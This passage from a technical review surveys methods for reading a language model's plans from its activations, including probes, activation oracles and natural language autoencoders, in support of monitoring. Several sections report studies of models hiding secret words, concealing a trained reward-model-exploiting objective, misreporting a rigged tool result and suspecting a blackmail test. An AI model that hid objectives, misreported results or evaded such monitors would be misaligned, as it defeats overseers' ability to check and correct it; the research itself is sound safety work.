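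The same variation causes false alarms when the probe uses the maximum token score. Suppose it raises an alarm when any token scores above 3.72, which an ordinary token does about once in 10,000 times. A text of 20 ordinary tokens then causes a false alarm in 0.2% of cases, since 1 − 0.9999²⁰ ≈ 0.002. With 10,000 tokens, the rate rises to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A threshold of 5 would lower it to about 0.3%, but the probe would then miss important tokens that score 4. The exact rates will differ in real text because the scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent. Longer texts still give more chances for a false alarm.

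A rolling window is a compromise. It weakens a single high score, but only by a fixed factor, however long the text is. It also picks up phrases in which no single token stands out. For example, ten consecutive tokens that each score 2 give a window average of 2, which is more than six times the standard deviation for a window of ordinary tokens (about 0.32).

### Probes that learn from short texts

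Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems at Google DeepMind, as they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes classify what a prompt asks for rather than what the model is going to write, but a probe for plans that pooled its scores over a long document would face the same effects of length.

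Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes only on short prompts. To make the long test prompts, they surrounded a short request with code from public repositories. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. The table gives the share of attacks that each probe missed and the share of ordinary prompts that it wrongly flagged.

| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
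|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The mean and attention probes missed most of the long attacks, as expected from the worked example. Their false alarm rates on long prompts were low only because they rarely raised any alarm.

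MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, uses several scoring vectors called heads. It adds up each head's highest score across all tokens. It detected nearly every long attack, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.3% on short prompts to 7.8% on long ones. With 20 heads, the rate rose from 1.1% to 82.1%. More heads give ordinary tokens more chances to score high by accident, which may explain the difference. However, results for this kind of pooling varied a lot between training runs, so the 82.1% may not be typical.

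The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.2%. An ordinary attention probe did about equally well when its training data included long prompts, so attention pooling can handle long texts if trained on them. But including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the processors' memory.

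The long attacks probably favour windows and maxima, because each attack is a short harmful request surrounded by unrelated code, and a probe can ignore everything outside the request. Kramár and colleagues also tested conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges only over several turns, and the selected probe missed 26% of them. A plan that runs through a whole document may be more like these conversations than like a single harmful request in a code base.

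They also set each probe's alarm threshold on data without long prompts, so some of the failures on long prompts could come from a poor threshold rather than a loss of information. AUROC would distinguish these causes because it measures how well each probe ranks long attacks above long ordinary prompts, without using a threshold.

### When averaging works

For some properties the mean is a good choice. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognize conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people.

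They compared six kinds of pooling: the four above, the last token's score alone, and a softmax version of attention, in which a token's own score determines its weight. Attention, softmax and the mean did best, with only small differences between them. Only these three take every token into account, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words. The maximum and the rolling window did almost as well on one set of medical dialogues, where individual words may have been enough to judge the stakes.

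This seems to contradict the Gemini results, but the texts here had at most 4,000 tokens, and the property is usually spread over the whole conversation. There were still signs of dilution. When McKenzie and colleagues asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people on the street, the harmless itinerary lowered the probe's score.

Attention pooling also introduces errors. In one example, the probe gave the word "jammer" a high score for stakes but put the most weight on "research" and "purposes", and it classified the text as low-stakes. In another, it classified a question about using an emergency exit for a food delivery as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe found only 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model that judged the text directly found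 55%.

The result for the last token matters for the outline decoder. The last token can attend to the whole conversation, so its activation could contain a summary of it, but the last-token probe did consistently worse than the mean. Information about a whole text that the model has read evidently doesn't always collect at the end in a form that a linear probe can use. The same may be true of text that the model is about to write, which makes it more plausible that the newline after a prompt contains only part of a plan. The comparison is imperfect, because a newline before a response may have a special role that the last token of an arbitrary conversation lacks.

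### Recognizing genre from averaged activations

A document's plan might consist partly of a sequence of text types, such as an explanation followed by instructions and some code. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues, 2025) took a first step towards predicting such sequences by testing whether a passage's type can be identified from a model's activations.

The researchers had Mistral-7B-Instruct respond to 669 varied prompts. GPT-4 Turbo divided the responses into passages and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people then removed mislabelled passages. The researchers took a second dataset from CORE, a collection of web pages, and merged its many categories into eight, including news reports, opinion and personal blogs. For each passage, they averaged Mistral-7B's activations at one layer over all tokens, then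 trained a range of standard classifiers on the averages.

The measure of success was the F1 score. For a given genre, precision P is the share of the classifier's predictions of that genre that are right, and recall R is the share of the genre's passages that it finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give 0.72. Averaging F1 over the genres gives rare genres the same weight as common ones. The best classifier reached 0.98 on the Mistral responses and 0.71 on CORE. CORE has more categories, and they overlap more. For example, a personal blog can easily contain opinion.

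As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same classifiers on activations from a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. These classifiers did worse on both datasets, and the team concluded that the classifiers trained on the original model's activations rely on real representations of genre rather than spurious correlations. But they later called the gap surprisingly small and suspected that the classifiers depend more on spurious correlations than on meaning.

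The later view seems more accurate. A network with random weights still turns different tokens into different vectors, so the average over a passage roughly indicates which words it contains. That is often enough to recognize a genre, because code is full of brackets and recipes are full of quantities. The control shows that training adds something, but it doesn't show that everything the probe finds in the trained model represents genre. A classifier that only counts words would be another useful baseline.

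The probe classifies the genre of a passage the model has already processed. To show planning, it would have to predict the genre of the next passage, a test that Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues leave to later research.

### Finding boundaries in the activations

Averaging over a passage requires deciding where it begins and ends. Blank lines are convenient boundaries, but Pochinkov and colleagues point out that paragraphs may not be the natural unit, especially in mathematics and code.

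The AI Safety Camp team therefore tried to find boundaries using the activations themselves. Their algorithm calculates the cosine similarity between the activations of different tokens at one layer and starts a new segment when the similarity drops below a threshold. If the similarities between neighbouring tokens are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 gives one boundary, at the third pair, and a threshold of 0.75 adds another at the second. The threshold determines whether the segments are more like sections or sentences.

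The algorithm works while the text is still being processed, so a monitor could use it during generation. The team found that the segments made sense, but reported no score comparing them with boundaries chosen by people or with a simple rule such as splitting at blank lines. They had also looked at attention patterns in about two texts, where some layers attended across paragraphs and others mostly within them. These results suggest that activations change at segment boundaries, but don't show that they mark those boundaries better than punctuation does.

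### Predicting later activations

The same team also tried to predict Mistral's activations later in a text. They took 100 tokens from the Pile, had Mistral generate 20 more, and trained models to predict either the activation at token 120 or a combination of the activations from tokens 100 to 120. They compressed the first 100 activations in several ways, including the mean, the maximum and a learned projection, and tried predictors ranging from simple networks to fine-tuned language models.

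The results were disappointing because the predictions were nearly the same whatever the input was. The team checked this by comparing every prediction with every real target in a grid. A good predictor would produce high similarities along the diagonal, where each prediction is compared with its own target. When the team replaced the activations with vectors from a sentence embedding model, a one-layer network produced a faint diagonal, but a more complex network with a lower training error did not.

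This failure is weak evidence that activations lack information about later text. Activations from different texts are similar enough that a predictor can get a fairly low squared error by always predicting the average activation. The activation at token 120 also depends heavily on the exact word there, which is hard to predict 20 tokens ahead. Subtracting the average activation first, or having the predictor pick the real continuation from several candidates, would reward it for what distinguishes one text from another.

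### Features for passages

Recent research on larger units of text has had more success by averaging over longer passages. It uses sparse autoencoders, which describe an activation as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Most sparse autoencoders describe one token at a time, and many of their features represent particular words or formatting.

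Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained sparse autoencoders on the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They used Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a dictionary of 65,536 features, and one billion tokens of text. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the average activation of the passage it receives, while the Cross-Chunk version predicts that of a neighbouring passage in the same document. Neighbouring passages share a subject but not their exact words, so the Cross-Chunk target should favour features that represent meaning.

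In a random sample of features, 34.8% from Mean-Chunk represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% from a standard token-level autoencoder. A feature counted if at least six of the ten texts in the test shared a concept that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain. Mean-Chunk was also better at detecting backtracking, in which a model gives up one approach and tries another. When giveaway words such as "wait" were removed, it found 66% of the cases, while the token-level methods found less than 5%.

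Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that have few words in common. It ranked the right partner among its top five candidates in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level method. The AI Safety Camp predictions failed to make this kind of distinction between texts, although the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

The 2026 paper *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* represents each sentence by the activation at its full stop and trains sparse autoencoders on these activations. It tests whether features correspond to a word in a grammatical role, such as "actor" as the subject. Such features describe the sentence that has just ended, not the next one.

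Cross-Chunk comes closer to predicting later text, but it doesn't show that a model plans. Wang and colleagues run the two passages through the model separately, so neither can influence the other, and they train the autoencoder to predict in both directions. When it predicts the earlier passage from the later one, it must be using something other than a plan, such as their shared subject, which would also help it predict forwards. A test of planning would have to use activations from a model that is writing the document, predict only forwards, and compare the result with a prediction from the visible text alone.

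## Can a model be trained to describe a plan in words?

The outline decoder needed SONAR to turn its prediction into text, and a sparse autoencoder needs someone to interpret its features. A language model that accepts activations as input could write the description itself. Patchscopes does this without training, but the model that receives the activation has not been trained to take one in place of a word. Researchers have since trained models for the task, either on questions with known answers or by rewarding descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation. Anthropic's Jacobian lens needs no second model, but it produces only single words. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on the outline of an unwritten document.

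### Questions and answers about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the question-and-answer approach in *LatentQA*. To make a training example, they put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before a piece of dialogue and run the target model on the combined text. A GPT model writes questions about the instruction, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and answers to them. Pan and colleagues then insert the target model's activations into a copy of that model and fine-tune the copy to answer correctly.

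Some of these questions are about text the model has not yet written. When the activations come only from the prompt, a question about tone is about the response to come. But the instruction states the tone, so the copy only has to recover what the model has just read.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles on this dataset and two others. The second dataset consists of seven yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In the third, the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Together, the three datasets have about a million examples. They trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

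The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, Karvonen and colleagues add the target model's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), dividing it by its length gives (0, 1), so h′ is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The rescaling gives every inserted vector the same length as the activation it is added to, whichever layer the vector came from.

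Karvonen and colleagues mostly tested whether oracles can reveal facts that a model has learned to hide. In the Taboo test, researchers had fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, models followed a hidden, encoded instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. On two of the three kinds of secret, the oracle also did at least as well as the best method that uses only the model's text, which has the model complete a sentence like "The secret is...".

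These secrets are things the target model already knows, not plans for later text. Only the task of predicting the next tokens deals directly with later text, and it covers at most 20 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues included this task to make the oracles better at other tasks, not to measure a planning horizon. It improved the oracles on most measures, even when the number of examples stayed the same. Half of the text for this task was pretraining data rather than the target model's own writing.

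*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) comes nearer to the scale of a document, but it uses documents the model has already processed. The researchers tried to use LatentQA as a baseline but could not reproduce it from the released code and checkpoint. They instead averaged Qwen3-4B-Instruct's activations over each document and patched the average into a prompt. When prompted for the document's topic, the model responded that the document was empty. A prompt that introduced a scientific abstract worked better, but the outputs only weakly resembled the documents, and 100 of 500 collapsed into repetition. The patching involved no training, so a trained oracle might do better.

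### Questions about unwritten reasoning

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on questions much closer to planning. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought from the target model into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. The oracle then received activations from the first part only.

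Replacing LatentQA's dataset with these questions raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310 on AObench, a set of tests that Bauer and colleagues built, where guessing scores 0. Further changes, such as using activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, raised the score to 0.435. But AObench covers many abilities, so the oracle's predictions of unwritten reasoning may not have improved as much.

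One of its tests does concern what comes next, since the oracle has to explain why Qwen3-8B is about to backtrack. An oracle of the original design scored 1.26 out of 5 given only the last activation and 2.10 given the last 50. With about 20 activations, it matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, and with 50 it did better. The reason for backtracking may therefore be spread over dozens of tokens, and a decoder that reads a single blank line would then miss most of it. But because backtracking is imminent in these examples, the test can't show whether an oracle could have predicted it several paragraphs earlier.

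Oracles also produce false statements. Bauer and colleagues' changes raised a score for avoiding them from 68.8% to 84.6%, but they report that hallucinations remain frequent. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking for agreement helps. In their tests on Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases got an answer. Agreement would be a less reliable guide to plans if an oracle were strongly biased toward the way a type of text usually continues, because all ten attempts could then repeat the same guess.

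### Natural language autoencoders

A researcher who uses an oracle has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method, developed at Anthropic and usually shortened to NLA, uses two models that both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation without seeing the original. One training step works as follows:

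1. Run the target model on a text and save an activation h from one of its middle or later layers.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token, and let the verbalizer write a description z.
3. Have the reconstructor produce an estimate ĥ from z alone.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared error |h − ĥ|².
5. Give the verbalizer a higher reward the smaller this error is, and adjust it to make well-rewarded descriptions more likely.

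The last step uses reinforcement learning because the verbalizer outputs separate words, and ordinary gradients can't pass through the choice of a word. An added penalty keeps the verbalizer from writing too differently from how it did at the start.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the NLA) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation).

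If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA gave an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some runs began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both models on summaries of text snippets, which alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. They later checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished NLAs' descriptions, translating them into French, or shuffling their points. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

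The summaries matter when using NLAs to find plans because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them after reading only the text up to the chosen token. It was prompted to identify the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer therefore began by learning to write expectations about later text, imitating guesses that Opus 4.5 had made without access to any activation. Reinforcement learning should discourage guesses that make the reconstruction worse, but harmless ones can survive.

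Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three models, but sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification test, for example, rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing NLAs.

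### What NLAs have revealed about later text

The clearest example of planning is a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentions a rabbit several times. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of the second line, so its distance from the line break is similar to that in Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments.

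To test whether this information affects the rhyme, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

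The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a word into a direction that changes the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer read "rabbit" from the activation, because the steering could also work if the verbalizer had guessed the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the added vector may simply make "mouse" more likely in general. When they replaced the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

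Another experiment avoids the problem of promoting a particular word. The user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions and steered with the difference at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it must have changed something the model uses to choose its answer. But the model's behaviour was fragile, and the effect of the reward formula didn't replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

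NLAs have also detected a property of a whole response, the language it is written in. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. A reader can predict the language of the response from this, but it is not a plan for the content. The researchers later found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language, which could explain the behaviour.

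The timing of information in the descriptions can help show whether a model planned what it did. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied, and a separate method for tracing the model's computation supported this. Because references to deception appeared only at the misreported answer and not before it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

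That conclusion depends on what the descriptions of earlier tokens don't mention, which is weak evidence. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. The descriptions could omit a plan to deceive in the same way.

### Invented details

The description of the couplet also includes details that were not in the text. It mentions a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a request for help with a poem. It also gives "rabbit" as the last word so far, when the last word was "it". A reader without the prompt would conclude that the model had already written "rabbit", not that it was about to. NLAs can therefore identify the right word but fail to distinguish past text from future text, which is a serious weakness in a method for reading plans.

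Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims against the text that Opus 4.6 had read. Claims about the general theme were more often right than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a relevant source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims that recurred at several of the last ten tokens were more likely to be true, and the researchers advise giving these more weight.

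All of this concerns text the model has already read. An equivalent test for plans would extract every claim about the rest of a response and compare it with what the model then writes. The test would have to use many kinds of text, since a couplet constrains its ending far more than an essay does.

A description can be false even when the activation can be reconstructed well from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can identify an activation but describe it wrongly. The misplaced "rabbit" may be an example. Saying that the text ends in "rabbit" could help the reconstructor as much as saying that the next line will end in "rabbit", because both indicate that the activation is related to rabbits.

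*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that descriptions from a related method by Chalnev were enough to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle of describing and rebuilding activations works, not that the descriptions are good. A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together may also develop shared habits, so *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes the jointly trained reconstructor's score from that of an independent one and judges each claim in a description separately.

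### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help to uncover why a model misbehaves. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score responses during training. One invented bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned about the biases from synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, and further training taught it to act on them and hide that it was doing so.

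An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model and could use various tools. With an NLA, it could identify the root cause without access to any of the model's training data. The researchers had not seen earlier tools do this reliably. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which included the fictional study, searching worked well on its own and the NLA added nothing.

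The NLA found a standing motive here. An auditor who knows this motive can predict that a recipe will include chocolate, perhaps long before the word appears, but not how the recipe will be organized. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the connection to reward models, but one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases.

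The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it too had learned about the Oxford study from the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training brought out this hidden knowledge. An auditor may not need to know whether the knowledge came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a model was computing at a given token.

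### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens has no second language model that could add knowledge of this kind. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives its definition. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

J(ℓ) is the average Jacobian from the layer-ℓ activation at position t to the final-layer activation at position t′. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t to the end of the text. To read an activation h, the method computes J(ℓ)h and applies the model's output step, as in the logit lens. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, at that position or later.

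Because the average includes later positions, the lens can pick up a word that the model isn't about to write next, but it can't show how far ahead that word is. Suppose a direction in the activation raises the score of "rabbit" by 1 at only one of the ten positions from t onwards. The average is 0.1 whether that position is the first or the last of the ten. If the lens listed "stress", "food" and "sleep", the words could reflect the sections of a planned article about migraine, but the list wouldn't show which comes first or whether the model will write about all three.

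A word on the list also doesn't have to appear in the output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", neither of which is in the prompt or the response. These words describe the model's progress through the task, which is closer to a present thought than to a plan for particular words. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they show the next token.

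The paper describes ways to extend the lens to longer phrases, but the lens may still not detect the routine structure of a text. When the researchers suppressed the patterns that the lens detects, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. If a model can write an ordinary paragraph without these patterns, they may not include the paragraph's structure.

Researchers can also use the lens to edit an activation. Each word has its own direction, and researchers can swap the amounts of two words and leave the rest unchanged. In a simplified example where the direction for "rabbit" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "mouse" is (0, 1, 0), the swap turns the activation (5, 1, 2) into (1, 5, 2). This is much more precise than activation patching, which replaces the whole vector.

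Such a swap at the end of a couplet's first line can test whether a rhyme word found by the lens influences the second line. A change in the final word alone would be weak evidence of a plan, because the direction for "mouse" is by definition one that tends to make the model say "mouse". The evidence would be stronger if the earlier words in the line also changed to lead naturally to a mouse, though the test would still cover only one word at the end of one line.

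### Does the description come from the activation?

A verbalizer is a language model with extensive knowledge. If it can recover the prompt from the activations, it can answer questions about the prompt as any reader could, without revealing anything about how the target model processed it. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility. They use "privileged information" to mean information that is accessible from a model's internals but not by prompting it.

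The first test, which earlier researchers had also used, asks for facts such as the currency of a country named in the input. Llama 3.1 8B, given the input text and no activations, was right 64% of the time on average. A verbalizer trained with Pan and colleagues' method also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. For a similar model from Mistral, the text alone gave 68%, higher than either method.

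Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. With the activations of all tokens, this also gave an average of 64%. The activations evidently preserve enough of the input for a verbalizer to answer by reconstructing it, though the result doesn't show that verbalizers do this. Reconstruction from a single activation was much less accurate.

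Next, they fine-tuned a target model on facts about invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. In the original dataset, PersonaQA, the facts fit the stereotypes associated with each name. A shuffled version breaks this link, and a fantasy version uses made-up names and answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over six attributes, such as country and favourite food.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
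|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained verbalizer's success almost disappeared when stereotypes no longer helped. Its answers for the shuffled people matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the target model had learned. Patchscopes' 12% is partly luck, because the method produces many outputs and is scored as correct if any of them contains the answer. The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret, because a verbalizer may be unable to spell a made-up word that wasn't in its training data, even if the activation contains some information about the word.

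Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the verbalizer had learned the fantasy facts and the target model had not. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the target did not contain those facts, but this one used facts from its own training and answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

This problem is worse for plans. If a verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model and recovers the prompt, it can continue the text itself, and its continuation will resemble the target's. It could name "rabbit" simply by completing the couplet. That prompt is only about a line long, so even one activation might contain enough of it for the verbalizer to do this.

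### Replies to the objection

Karvonen and colleagues answered with their own copy of the shuffled PersonaQA. They trained their oracles on the original models and applied them to models fine-tuned on the invented people. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The facts were in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training, so at least some of the right answers must have come from the activations. The Taboo results support this conclusion.

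In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of the original model. If both models read the same prompt, subtraction should remove much of the information about its text. The NLAs still recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an NLA can't copy its whole input, because its descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and many of the texts are longer. But they found that descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the input. They also concede that a verbalizer could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It wouldn't need to copy the whole input to do this, since the gist of a prompt is often enough to guess how the text will continue.

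These replies show that verbalizers can convey something beyond the input text, but the evidence comes from facts that fine-tuning put into a model's weights. A plan, by contrast, normally follows from the prompt and from knowledge that the verbalizer shares. AObench includes a more relevant test, in which the oracle receives activations for the same tokens after different contexts, and its answers should reflect those differences. An oracle that only identifies the tokens would fail, but one that uses the activations to reconstruct the earlier context and then makes its own prediction could pass.

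Bauer and colleagues also made the most direct comparison by training a model on the same questions as the oracle but giving it all the text up to that point instead of activations. It performed about as well. They ran this only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. Even if the result were firm, equal scores would show only that the oracle is no better for monitoring than a model that reads the text. The activations could still contain a plan, because the text-only model was a copy of the target and could recompute the same activations as it read.

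## How can a plan the model holds be told from a guess the probe makes?

A model that Bauer and colleagues trained on the visible text alone did about as well as their activation oracle. In principle, a strong enough text-only model can always match a probe, because a language model computes its activations from the visible text, and so they can't contain information about later text that the visible text lacks. A successful probe shows only that the information is easy to extract from the activations. The model may have already worked out what it will write, or the activations may represent the prompt clearly and the probe may have learned what usually follows such prompts.

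### Why activations contain no more than the text

Write x for the visible text, h = f(x) for the activations that a model computes from it, and y for some property of the later text, such as its length. The data-processing inequality states that

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y),

where I is mutual information. Processing can lose information about y but never add any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, an early language model from Google. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the model's representations.

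The inequality assumes a single model with fixed weights. In the Taboo tests, researchers compared several models with different secret words. The models' activations depended on their weights as well as the text, so they could contain a secret that the prompt did not. This exception doesn't apply when a researcher looks for plans in a single model.

Real probes can miss information that a model holds. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much more BERT reveals about a word's part of speech than fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In theory the difference can't be negative. Their estimate was positive in five languages but slightly negative in the other six, reaching −0.13 bits in Turkish. The estimates fell below zero because the probes had limited data to learn from. A plan probe could do worse than a text-only predictor for the same reason, especially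 if the probe has as many inputs as the ParaScope map. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers measure how easily a probe can extract information, but they leave it to others to define ease.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, a different team from the one behind Tele-Lens, supply such a definition. They start from the example of intercepted messages in code. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation could break the code. To a reader who can't break it, they are useless. The definition therefore depends on a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes:

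H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any predictor f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The symbol ∅ means that the predictor receives no input. Usable information is how much X improves the best prediction a predictor in V can make. If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, processing X can create usable information, for example by decoding a message.

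Suppose a prompt describes two switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the model will answer "yes" if exactly one of them is on. A linear probe given the two switch settings can do no better than guess, so the settings contain 0 bits of information about the answer that the probe can use. If the model then computes a number at the end of the prompt that is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, a linear probe on that number gets 1 bit. Mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model has done this computation. Wu and colleagues' sine task relied on the same logic, since a linear probe could not have computed the sines itself.

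In ordinary text, it is less clear where the usable information comes from, because a probe can add its own knowledge of recipes to any activation from which it can easily read "recipe". To find out what the activations add, a researcher has to compare them with the text.

The obvious comparison is to subtract the text-only score from the probe's score, but this can miss a real contribution. Suppose features of the text predict the length of responses to ordinary requests, while the activations do so only for unusual ones. Each predictor might be right 70% of the time alone and 85% when combined. Subtraction gives a difference of zero. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline B to both probes:

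Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

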